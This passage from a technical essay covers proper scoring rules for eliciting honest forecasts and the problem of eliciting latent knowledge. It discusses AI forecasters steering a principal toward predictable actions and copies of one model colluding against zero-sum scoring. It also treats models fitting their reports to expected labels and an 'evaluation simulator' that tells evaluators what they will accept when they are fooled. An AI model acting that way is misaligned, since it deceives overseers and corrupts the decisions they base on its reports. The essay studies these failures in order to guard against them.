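where y is 1 if the chosen action succeeds and 0 if it fails, and p is her forecast for that action. Here higher is better. Damani and colleagues later trained language models with the same formula. Honesty about an action with probability p again earns p² on average, so the expert expects 0.36 from A and only 0.01 from B. She therefore wants the principal to choose A and has a strict incentive to forecast it correctly. She can say anything about B that does not make it look better than A.

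With more than two outcomes, the principal can replace success with a utility, a number for how much he values each outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if the principal always follows the recommendation and a rule never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse action, the rule can strictly elicit nothing about the recommended action's outcomes except their expected utility.

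Suppose the hospital's managers value each working power line equally. Each line has a 0.7 chance of holding under either of two actions, but the lines fail independently under the first action and together under the second. Both actions have the same expected utility, so the expert's expected score from honesty must be the same for both. Otherwise, she would recommend the action with the better score even if its expected utility were slightly lower. The curve of honest expected losses is therefore flat between the two distributions, and so is its tangent there. This means she can recommend the second action but report that the lines fail independently without worsening her expected score.

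Chen and Kash say that a version of the reward rule for many outcomes strictly elicits the distribution for the chosen action. But its reward depends on the forecast only through the expected utility, so this version also fails to distinguish between forecasts with the same expected utility.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all suitable rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. In the example with A and B, each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises by 0.5 for each share she buys. She stops at 1.2 shares, when the price reaches 0.6, and so reveals the probability of success. She pays 0.36 in total for shares worth 0.72 to her, so her expected reward is still 0.36. The shares also give her a reason to recommend the best action. With several experts, the same result implies that no expert should be able to profit from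 the project's failure.

A principal can learn more if he knows that no two actions have nearly equal expected utilities. Boeken and colleagues assume that these utilities differ by more than a known amount Δ. They reward the expert with the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The score term is too small to make a worse action attractive, but it rewards her for correctly reporting the whole distribution for the chosen action. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and two actions might differ by only 0.01, the reward for accuracy can be only about 0.01, so noise could easily obscure the incentive to report dependence correctly.

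All these rules also require the principal to include his utility in the payment. For advanced AI systems, this may be the hardest part, because people often can't specify how much they value each possible outcome.

### Making experts compete

Hudson avoids specifying a utility by scoring at least two experts against each other. Each expert's loss is her own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. With two experts and the Brier score, the first expert's expected loss is

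(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²,

where q is the true probability for the chosen action. The uncertainty q(1 − q) has cancelled. An expert no longer gains when the principal picks an action that is easy to predict, since her rival gains just as much.

The principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast he receives for it, then takes the action that looks best. In the earlier example, actions A and B have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. If one expert reports 0 for A and the other is honest, the principal still takes A, and the dishonest expert's net loss is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. If both report 0 for A, he takes B and both have a net loss of 0. But either could then lower her net loss by 0.36 by reporting honestly, which would make him take A. If both exaggerate B, either can do better than her rival by correcting her own report, because the rival's exaggeration still makes the principal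 take B.

Hudson proves the general result by the same reasoning. In any equilibrium, where no expert can do better by changing only their own report, every expert has an expected score of zero. If an exaggeration went undetected or the best action was understated, some expert could expect to score above zero. The principal therefore takes the action he would prefer if he knew the truth, and all experts honestly forecast its outcome. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and experts alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

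Competition can elicit more about the chosen action than its expected utility, because the forecasts can cover a full distribution over outcomes. For other actions, honesty doesn't lower a forecaster's expected score, but it isn't strictly rewarded either. A principal willing to choose at random among several good actions can elicit honest forecasts for all of them without any chance of taking a terrible one.

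Subtracting a rival's score can also help when forecasts directly influence the outcome. If the concert's chance of selling out depends in the same way on the average of two published reports, each forecaster does best to report 0.6, no matter what the other forecaster reports.

The proof assumes that every expert knows the true probabilities. An example that Chen and Kash take from Othman and Sandholm's work on markets shows why this matters. An expert believes that two actions succeed with probabilities 0.80 and 0.75, and the existing forecasts are 0.80 and 0.30. If she is paid for improving on the existing forecast for the chosen action, an honest report earns her nothing, because the principal takes the first action, whose forecast was already right. If she reports 0.81 for the second action, the principal takes that one, and she gains about 0.20 for correcting its forecast.

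The same thing can happen under Hudson's mechanism if a rival mistakenly reports 0.30 for the second action. The harm can also be greater. Suppose the true probabilities are again 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and a rival honestly but wrongly reports 0.3 and 0.5. If the better-informed expert tells the truth, the principal takes A and she beats her rival by 0.09. If she also reports 0.3 for A, the principal takes B and she beats her rival by 0.16, so she has an incentive to hide the better action. Experts who knew how their information differed might behave differently, but the theorem does not cover them.

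### The toy experiment and collusion

Hudson tested the mechanism in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences saw the forecasts and was more likely to take actions that looked better. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the log score and deliberately rewarded manipulation by letting the training signal include each forecast's effect on the principal's choice.

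Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more competitors.

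In one version of the training, each model competed against an exact copy of itself. The copies always scored the same, so changing the chosen action could not change the difference between their scores, and there was no training signal for manipulation. Hudson reports that this version behaved like training with the effect on the principal's choice removed. The experiment confirms that subtracting the other model's score works in gradient training, but it is weak evidence about models that have different information or plan their reports strategically.

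Experts might also collude. If one expert is honest and knows the true probabilities, the others can't expect to gain jointly against her, because no report has a higher expected score than hers on any action. Hudson proves that the mechanism also works when groups of experts can coordinate to improve their scores. But if all the experts submit the same false forecasts, they all receive zero, just as they would for honesty. Experts who share an outside interest in the principal's choice could therefore collude without lowering their scores. Each could gain by breaking the agreement, which might deter people who distrust each other. But copies of one AI system may reason alike, and if none of them breaks the agreement, the competition doesn't protect the principal.

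Training a capable model this way also raises a practical problem, because in pre-training a model learns from existing data, which its predictions can't affect. In a reply on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, an online post about the project, its author is unsure that any method using only such data can produce incentives that carry over to cases where predictions do affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues mention the mechanism in 2025 as another way around their impossibility result, but they test their own estimates on synthetic data instead. No one appears to have tested zero-sum scoring with large language models or real decisions since the toy experiment.

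## Outcomes that are hidden, noisy or checked selectively

Even when experts compete, someone must observe what happens after the principal acts. But many parts of a predictive model concern things that nobody observes, or that people record with errors or only in some cases. What a scoring rule can achieve in these cases depends on how much the scorer knows about how the record relates to the truth.

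### Why no rule can elicit a hidden variable

Suppose a valve inside a sealed tank is either open or closed, and the only evidence is a sensor that reads "open" or "closed". A forecaster reports a joint distribution for the valve and the sensor. The scorer sees only the reading z, so the loss has the form S(P, z), where P is the report. If the forecaster believes Q, her expected loss is

Σ_z Q(z) S(P, z),

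where Q(z) is the probability she gives to the reading z. The state of the valve does not appear in this expression.

Suppose two different beliefs, Q₁ and Q₂, give the same probabilities to the readings. Any given report then has the same expected loss under both beliefs. A strictly proper rule would have to make reporting Q₁ better in expectation than reporting Q₂ for someone who believes Q₁, and worse for someone who believes Q₂, so no such rule exists.

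For example, one forecaster believes the valve is open with probability 0.8 and the sensor always matches it. Another believes the valve is open with probability 0.2 and the sensor always reverses it. Both expect the reading "open" with probability 0.8, but they draw opposite conclusions about the valve from any reading. More readings don't distinguish the forecasters if the second's beliefs about the valve are always the same as the first's with open and closed swapped.

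If the scorer has outside knowledge that the valve is open more than half the time, he can rule out the second belief. But knowing how often the valve is open doesn't help if both forecasters think it is equally likely to be open or closed, even though they still disagree about what each reading means.

### Correcting for known errors

A sensor that always reverses the truth is as useful as one that always matches it, if the scorer knows which kind it is. A scorer who knows how often random errors occur can correct for those too.

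Suppose a labeller records 1 if an event happened and 0 if it didn't, but flips the label at random 20% of the time. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.9 expects the label to be 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Under the ordinary Brier score, she expects a loss of 0.218 if she reports 0.9 and 0.192 if she reports 0.74, so she does better by understating her belief.

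Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct for this with a method from machine learning research on noisy labels. Let a be the chance that the label is 0 when the event happened, and b the chance that it is 1 when the event didn't happen. For any strictly proper score S, the goal is a new score R whose average over the labelling errors equals S on the true outcome. For a report q, this gives two equations:

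(1 − a) R(q, 1) + a R(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

b R(q, 1) + (1 − b) R(q, 0) = S(q, 0).

The solution is

R(q, 1) = [(1 − b) S(q, 1) − a S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − a) S(q, 0) − b S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

In the example, a report of 0.9 gets a loss of −0.257 if the label is 1 and 1.077 if it is 0. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.09, the same as if the labels were always right. Reporting 0.74 now gives her an expected loss of 0.116, so she again does best by reporting honestly.

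The correction makes the scores noisier. With 20% of labels flipped, distinguishing two reports about this event takes about six times as many cases as with perfect labels. With 45% flipped, it takes about 280 times as many. If a + b = 1, the label has no connection to the event and the formula divides by zero.

The correction also assumes that, given the true outcome, labelling errors are unrelated to what the forecaster knows. Suppose she believes an event has probability 0.9 but knows it is hard to label, so the labeller errs 40% of the time instead of the usual 20%. She then expects the label 1 with probability 0.58, and she gets her best expected corrected score by reporting 0.63 instead of 0.9. A system that recognises which cases confuse its labellers therefore has an incentive to fit its reports to the labels it expects instead of reporting its beliefs about the events.

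### Estimating the errors from other people's reports

When the scorer has no labels, Liu and colleagues use another forecaster's report as a noisy substitute for the outcome. They choose a peer at random and draw a yes or no using the peer's probability, so a report of 0.7 becomes "yes" 70% of the time. The scorer can use how often peers agree to estimate how often these answers are wrong.

Suppose that the true answer is yes for a proportion p of the questions. Let u be the chance that a peer's answer is yes when the truth is yes, and v the chance that it is yes when the truth is no. If peers err independently, the chances that one, two or three of them all answer yes are

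p u + (1 − p) v,

p u² + (1 − p) v²,

p u³ + (1 − p) v³.

The scorer can measure all three frequencies without knowing any true answers. For example, frequencies of 0.62, 0.46 and 0.361 have two solutions. In one, p = 0.7, u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, so peers are wrong 20% of the time. In the other, p = 0.3, u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, so peers are wrong 80% of the time. As with the reversing sensor, the scorer can't tell which solution is right without knowing whether yes is the true answer to more than half the questions. Liu and colleagues prove that knowing this is enough, and that agreement among four or more peers adds no information.

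With enough questions and forecasters, honest reporting is then each forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the average of the others' reports is at least somewhat informative about the truth. The proof assumes that the questions are independent and similar, that each forecaster uses the same strategy on all of them, and that forecasters' information is independent given the truth.

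Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human answers, including geopolitical forecasts and trivia questions. They compared each person's surrogate score with their score against the true outcomes. For both the Brier and log scores, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets, while the best of four rival methods reached that level in at most 6. Surrogate scores rose only about 0.8 points for each point of true Brier or log score, so the method made poor forecasters look somewhat better than they were. Shared mistakes would have this effect, but the paper does not establish the cause.

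The test shows that the scores can measure accuracy, but it doesn't test whether they encourage honesty, because the forecasters were not answering to earn them. Even accuracy is hard to confirm when the truth stays hidden. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores to weight people's forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, and acknowledges that, without the true answers, the project can't establish whether it identified the best experts.

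### Paying people to agree

An older approach, peer prediction, rewards each person for an answer that helps predict someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Suppose two inspectors scan each of a utility's buried cables. Corrosion affects 30% of the cables, and each inspector independently sees signs of it in 80% of corroded cables and 20% of sound ones. An inspector who sees signs should give a 58% chance that her colleague sees them too, and one who sees none should give 26%. The scorer, who knows these figures, asks each inspector whether she saw signs, converts her answer into the matching forecast of her colleague's answer, and grades that forecast with the Brier score.

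If her colleague is honest, an inspector who saw signs expects a loss of 0.244 for "yes" and 0.347 for "no". One who saw none expects 0.191 for "no" and 0.294 for "yes". The honest report has the lower expected loss in both cases, so honesty is an equilibrium.

There are also uninformative equilibria, in which inspectors ignore the scans and get better scores than honest inspectors do. If her colleague always says no, an inspector does best to say no as well, and her loss is 0.067. If both always say yes, they lose 0.177. Honest inspectors lose 0.211 on average.

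Later methods use many questions and remove the reward for giving the same answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed an early version in 2013, which pays inspectors for how often they agree on the same cable minus how often their answers match on different cables. Honest inspectors agree on 68% of cables but would match on 53% of randomly paired ones, so they earn 0.15. Inspectors who always say "no" earn nothing. But if two inspectors both report the opposite of what they find, they also earn 0.15. Liu and colleagues note that methods which make honesty the best-paid equilibrium generally have at least one other equilibrium that pays as much.

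The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if the scorer doesn't know how common corrosion is or how reliable the inspectors are. Each inspector gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and scores the predictions with a proper rule. If many inspectors examine a corroded cable, 80% see signs of corrosion and answer yes. Those who saw signs predict 58% yes answers and the rest predict 26%, so the average prediction is about 50%, and "yes" earns a reward. An inspector who sees signs expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, because what she saw is evidence about what the others saw.

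Prelec's guarantee requires many respondents with the same starting beliefs, and even then honesty is one equilibrium among others. Frongillo and Waggoner report that Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) found a related method that needs only three people and one question.

All these methods assume that people's answers are connected only through the truth, which is doubtful for AI models because they may share training data, design or even an ancestor. Suppose three copies of one model always give the same answers, are wrong 20% of the time, and say yes to 62% of questions. The three agreement frequencies are all 0.62, so solving the equations gives an error rate of zero. The surrogate score then reduces to the ordinary Brier score against the copies' answers, and a forecaster who believes 0.9 again gets the best expected score by reporting 0.74.

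Rewarding agreement can make this worse. If two models answer "yes" whenever a cable's serial number is odd, they always agree on the same cable and match half the time on different ones, so their reward is 0.5, more than three times the reward for honest inspection. Liu and colleagues state that if forecasters can coordinate through shared side information like this, no method can elicit honest predictions without access to the truth. The models wouldn't have to plan this, since training on the reward could reinforce any feature they both happened to respond to. The 14 data sets are weak evidence about this danger because they come from people, many of whom worked separately.

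### Checking only some cases

A scorer who can observe the truth in some cases doesn't need to rely on agreement. If a crew digs up a random 5% of the cables, the utility can score only the forecasts for those cables, using a strictly proper rule.

A proper score is also safer than a simple penalty for exaggeration when tests are noisy. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies people who report their own competence to an organiser who can test them. Penalties work if the tests always identify liars and honest people are never penalised. With noisy tests, an honest person can fall short of her claim through bad luck, so the paper uses proper scoring rules in that case.

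In practice, people often check only after something goes wrong. If the scorer looks only at cases where an event occurred, the Brier score is (1 − q)² in every scored case, and a forecaster does best to report 1 for any event she thinks possible. More generally, suppose he checks a fraction w₁ of the cases where the event occurred and w₀ of those where it didn't. A forecaster who believes p then does best to report

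p w₁ / (p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀).

Suppose crews dig up 90% of corroded cables, because those tend to fail, but only 10% of sound ones, and forecasts are scored only for the cables dug up. A forecaster who believes a cable has a 0.2 chance of being corroded will then report 0.69. Dividing each score by the chance that a cable in that condition is dug up removes the distortion, as it did for actions that a principal rarely takes. But the scorer must know the chance for both corroded and sound cables, and neither can be zero.

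*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in public judgements of forecasts. If the public evaluates forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

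They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew a signal that explained a third of the variance. A second forecaster knew only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average losses on all outcomes and on only those above 1.64, the highest 5%.

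| Forecaster | CRPS, all | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all | Log score, highest 5% | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution only | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores worst across all outcomes but best when only the extreme ones are scored. This reversal occurs only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict. With a strong enough signal, the ideal forecaster scores best on the extreme outcomes too.

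The last column shows a proper way to emphasise extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses only thresholds above 1.64, whereas the ordinary CRPS uses all of them. The weighted version still scores every outcome, so the extremist is also penalised for false alarms on ordinary days. It is not strictly proper, because it ignores how a forecast divides probability below 1.64. It also may not detect errors better than an unweighted score. In tests against a forecast with the wrong tails, the ordinary log score was at least competitive with the weighted scores.

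*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. An evaluator could collect every case in which the forecaster gave a probability near 0.7 and count how often the event occurred. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should have occurred in about 70% of those cases, however extreme the events were.

### When observation stops too early

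Time limits also affect which outcomes the scorer sees. Suppose the utility wants the probability that a cable fails within two years. Out of 100 cables, 20 will fail in the first year and 20 in the second. After one year, the utility sells a random half of the 80 that still work and loses track of them. It sees the first 20 failures, 10 of the later ones, and 30 cables that last the full two years. Half of these 60 known cables failed, so scoring only known cases rewards a report of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.4. Statisticians call the lost cases censored.

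The usual remedy weights each known case by one divided by its chance of remaining under observation. First-year failures count once and the other known cases count twice, which gives 40 failures in 100. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that the expected weighted score equals the Brier score without censoring.

Several common scores lack a suitable correction. Avati and co-authors proposed a survival version of the CRPS that scores each cable at every time up to its sale and ignores later times. At the two-year mark in the example, it therefore also favours a failure probability of 0.5. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that this score is improper even if censoring is unrelated to the time of failure. It also reports a finding by Rindt and co-authors that the weighted Brier score is generally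 improper if the chance of censoring depends on known features, such as a cable's age, that the weights ignore.

A log score for censored data doesn't need the weights. If a cable fails, the score uses the forecast density at the time of failure. If the utility sells the cable first, it uses the forecast probability that the cable lasts at least until the sale. Zobolas and colleagues prove that this score is strictly proper under some conditions, including that the densities are positive at all times and that every cable would eventually fail or leave the study.

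They also argue that the weighted Brier score is biased when some cables would never fail and some would never leave the study, even if the weights are exactly right. Suppose a cable has a 0.6 chance of surviving to some date, half the cables remain uncensored at that date, and 10% would never fail or leave the study. By their formula, the best report of survival is 0.5 rather than 0.6. But the formula covers only cables with a finite recorded time, so it omits that 10%. A real study would record those cables as still working at the last inspection, and the bias disappears if the scorer counts them as survivors.

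Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) offer a more general solution in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then score it. If observation stops after two years, the scorer combines the probability the forecast gives to later failures into one outcome, "still working at two years". If a cable fails and the scorer doesn't know when observation would have ended, he averages the score over the possible end dates.

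This score is strictly proper for the part of the distribution the study can observe. Two forecasts that agree up to two years and differ afterwards get the same score, so a claim about five-year risk is an extrapolation. The method also assumes that the time of failure and the time of censoring are independent given the known features. If the utility sells cables that its engineers suspect are failing, and the known features don't record that suspicion, the wrong forecast can get the better score, and it is generally impossible to tell from the data how large the error is.

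The forecast must not influence the correction, but some earlier scores calculate their weights from the forecast. Jonkers and colleagues compared these scores with their own in four simulated settings, each with five forecasts. Their own scores always ranked the true forecast first. A Brier score with forecast-dependent weights ranked it second in one setting and last in another, where the researchers had designed the false forecasts to exploit the weights.

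They also trained networks to generate joint distributions of several failure times, using a censored version of the energy score. One test had ten event times per case. The table compares the trained networks with the true distribution.

| Forecast | Energy score on censored outcomes | Energy score on complete outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.31 | 9.46 |
| Network trained with the censored score | 1.34 | 14.26 |
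| Network trained as if censoring times were event times | 1.64 | 16.51 |

The first network performed almost as well as the true distribution on the outcomes that a real study could observe, but far worse than it on the complete outcomes, which only the simulation could provide. An evaluator with only the censored data could not have detected this gap.

### Hidden states with simulated outcomes

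Scientists often need to estimate hidden physical states, such as the full state of the atmosphere from scattered measurements. The correct answer is a probability distribution over states given all the measurements so far. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained networks to produce this distribution. They took the outcomes from simulations, where the true state is known at every moment.

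The software simulates a system and generates noisy measurements of it. At each step, the network receives a set of possible states and the latest measurement, and produces an updated set. The software scores this set against the true simulated state using the energy score. The theorem on conditional distributions applies, with the history of measurements as the situation and the state as the outcome. With unlimited data and samples, and a network flexible enough to represent the correct distribution, the expected score is lowest exactly when the network reports that distribution.

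One of their test systems resembles the valve. Its state is a number v between 0 and 1, and the measurement is cos(2πv) plus noise. The average measurement is the same for v and 1 − v, so the correct distribution often has two peaks. If 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, giving each a probability of one half has an expected CRPS of 0.15, while putting all the probability on either value, or on the midpoint, has an expected CRPS of 0.30.

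The network trained with the energy score reproduced both peaks with as few as 10 samples. The same network trained only to minimise the error of its average did not, and neither did four standard methods that used up to 3,000 samples. Bach and colleagues judged this against a much larger calculation with a million samples, which they did not use in training. The energy-score network was also the most accurate in nearly all their tests on the Lorenz '63 system, a three-variable model of convection, where it was given measurements of only one variable.

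In these experiments, the score can elicit beliefs about the hidden state because the state is hidden only from the network. The network learns the inferences that are correct in the simulated world. Suppose engineers train a network on a simulation in which the sensor always reports the valve's position correctly. When the sensor reads "open", the network will be certain that the valve is open. If the real sensor always reports the opposite of the valve's position, the network will be wrong every time. Comparing simulated readings with real ones can reveal many faults in a simulation, but it can't reveal this one if the real valve is open exactly when the simulated valve would be closed, because the readings will match.

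## Formal limits on eliciting latent knowledge, and tests inside the model

Without a trustworthy simulation to supply the hidden truth, developers can train a system on questions they can check and hope that it answers other questions in the same way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and planning software that searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever is happening. The model may contain the information that the pictures will be false, but the predicted pictures don't reveal this.

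The developers could train the model on cases where they know the answer, then ask it what is really happening. An honest reporter, which answers with what its own model of the world implies, would score perfectly in that training. So would an evaluation simulator, which answers with what its evaluator would judge correct. Their answers match whenever the evaluator is right but differ when the cameras fool her, which is when she most needs an honest answer. Researchers call the problem of reliably training an honest reporter "eliciting latent knowledge".

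### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution. Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about weather reports, each of which gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded.

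A causal influence diagram represents this situation as a graph. Circles stand for things that happen by chance, such as the measurements and the sunshine. A square stands for the system's answer, and a diamond for its reward. Arrows into the square show that the system has access to the question and the three measurements when it answers. Sunshine affects the temperature, so arrows also run from the sunshine to the measurements, and the system can infer something about the sunshine from the measurements. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't see.

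A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for anyone else. The problem concerns variables that are latent for the person asking the questions. The system may estimate them more accurately because it has more data or draws better conclusions from the same data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone sends its operator camera pictures and laser distance readings, but the operator can't interpret the laser readings. The sizes of nearby objects are latent for both the operator and the drone's software, but the software can estimate them much better.

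The diagram can also represent a change in the environment, such as a switch to reports from a country where the temperature averages 20 degrees instead of 10. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward after any such change. For example, if a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, while the reward depends on readings from another station, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the jammed gauge.

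To define honesty, the researchers add a second diagram for the agent's own model of the environment, which may be wrong. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value in the agent's model given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even when they are wrong.

This kind of honesty conveys much less than an honest probability. A system that gives sunshine a 51% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance both honestly answer "sunny". The lost information can be important. If each of twenty cables independently has a 10% chance of being corroded, the honest answer for each cable is "not corroded", although there is an 88% chance that at least one is corroded.

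### When honest answers are true

The paper's first theorem shows that an agent's honest answers are also truthful if its observations determine the answer and it is capable enough. Its best guess is then always correct.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that earns nearly the best possible reward under a wide range of changes must have learned how the variables in its environment depend on each other. If the agent's expected reward never falls short of the best possible by more than δ, each conditional probability in its model differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ.

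Friedl and colleagues combine these probabilities along the diagram using the chain rule, and show that the error in the agent's probability for the answer, given its observations, also shrinks in proportion to δ. If the observations determine the answer, the correct value has a true probability of 1. Once the error is below one half, the agent gives the correct value a probability above one half, so this value is its best guess.

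The paper describes the condition on the observations as being "in a position to correctly guess" the answer. This is stricter than it sounds, since the paper proves that the observations must settle the answer with probability 1. If the measurements make sunshine only 80% likely, the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and Everitt's result also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward, which rules out self-fulfilling forecasts. The best way to answer must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without learning them.

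Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty even when these conditions fail. An agent that receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one maximizes its expected score by giving the value it considers most probable. In practice, however, someone has to judge which answers are correct.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose the developers judge whether the sun was shining by looking at a webcam. Their verdict becomes another variable in the diagram, and the agent receives 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

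Suppose that on humid mornings, when the lens mists over, the measurements imply an 80% chance of sunshine, but the evaluator says "not sunny" 90% of the time. An agent then earns 0.1 on average for answering "sunny" and 0.9 for answering "not sunny". Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes by the evaluator learnable, because the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Their second theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

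The reward calculation shows that such an agent gives the wrong answer. The proof uses the first theorem to show that the agent doesn't believe this answer, so strictly it covers only questions that the agent's observations settle. But an agent whose model matched the world exactly would be dishonest here even if its observations didn't settle the question, since it would give sunshine the true probability of 80%.

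Random mistakes do less harm. If the evaluator reverses 20% of her verdicts at random, the answer more likely to be true is still more likely to match her verdict, so an honest answer earns the most on average. Single answers are more robust to such errors than probabilities, which the errors distort unless the scorer corrects for them.

The third theorem, the impossibility result, concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The webcam works on every training day and only later freezes on a sunny picture. During training, the same answers are best for an agent that aims to tell the truth and for one that aims to match the evaluator. An agent that skilfully matches the evaluator in all circumstances therefore earns the highest possible reward, and no one can tell it from an honest agent by its training behaviour. When the webcam later shows a sunny picture on a rainy day,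 the agent answers "sunny". A training method that could produce any agent with the best training performance could therefore produce this one.

The theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under this assumption, no method based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of failure. The result depends heavily on the assumption. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and they might favour honesty.

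They might also favour the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls the two possibilities a "direct translator" and a "human simulator", and considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster. One proposal for favouring honesty in training was to reward answers that change when the predicting model's internal state changes. The Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses this internal state only as a source of random numbers. It picks a random world from those the human would consider possible, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary with the internal state as required, but don't reveal what the state represents.

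Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. An advanced system might instead model the weather with quantities that correspond to no human concept, and it would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer about sunshine. Their questions cover only the values of variables, not the causal relationships between them, which are also part of a predictive model.

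### Incentives that end with the score

A proper scoring rule is designed to reward honest reports, but Friedl and colleagues explain that it provides an incentive only in cases that someone scores. They compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands it over to the winner. A language model in everyday use usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so training must make it honest in cases that nobody will score.

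Random spot checks extend the incentive to unscored answers, but only on questions that someone could check. The webcam example also involves a situation that never arises in training. As with the theorem on conditional distributions, an average score doesn't constrain answers about such situations.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mentions a second difference, that scoring rules usually apply to probabilities, while the paper studies plain assertions such as "the sun is shining". It cites Heinrich's (2014) result that no scoring rule can elicit the mode, or most probable value, of a distribution. But that result concerns continuous distributions, in which every exact value has probability zero. The paper's variables are discrete, and a reward for correct answers does elicit the most probable of finitely many values. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and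 rain and fog 0.2 each expects to earn 0.6 by answering "sunshine" and 0.2 by answering "rain" or "fog". The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't depend on the lack of a suitable rule for single answers.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The theorem's argument also works for systems that report probabilities, although the theorem does not directly cover them. An honest reporter gives the probability that the sun is shining, while an evaluation simulator gives the probability that the evaluator will say it is. If the evaluator is always right during training, the two probabilities are equal on every training day. For example, if the measurements on a training day imply a 0.7 chance of sunshine, both report 0.7.

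Strict propriety makes 0.7 the only best report on that day, but both systems give it, so the score can't tell them apart. Their reports differ only once the webcam freezes on a sunny picture. If the measurements then imply a 0.1 chance of sunshine, the honest reporter reports 0.1 and the simulator reports nearly 1.

Asking for a joint distribution over many variables doesn't remove the problem either. A simulator can report the joint distribution that a careful evaluator would accept, given the pictures she sees. That distribution is a complete and internally consistent predictive model, so consistency checks would not expose the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's simulator, which picks random worlds that a human would consider possible, could supply samples from such a distribution.

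Full distributions make some differences easier to detect if the developers can find out the truth. Suppose that haze makes the webcam unreliable, and that on some days the honest reporter gives sunshine a 0.6 chance while the simulator gives "sunny" a 0.95 chance of being the verdict. Both would say "sunny" if asked for a single answer. If the developers send someone to the site and use the Brier score, the honest reporter's expected loss is 0.24 and the simulator's is 0.36, both calculated using the honest reporter's probabilities.

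Accurate labels for difficult cases are therefore especially valuable in training, and inaccurate ones are especially harmful. On a day when the webcam has frozen on a sunny picture and the true chance of sunshine is 0.1, scoring against a visit to the site gives the honest reporter an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.90 for a simulator that says 1. Scoring against the webcam favours the simulator, which gets a penalty of 0 while the honest reporter gets 0.81.

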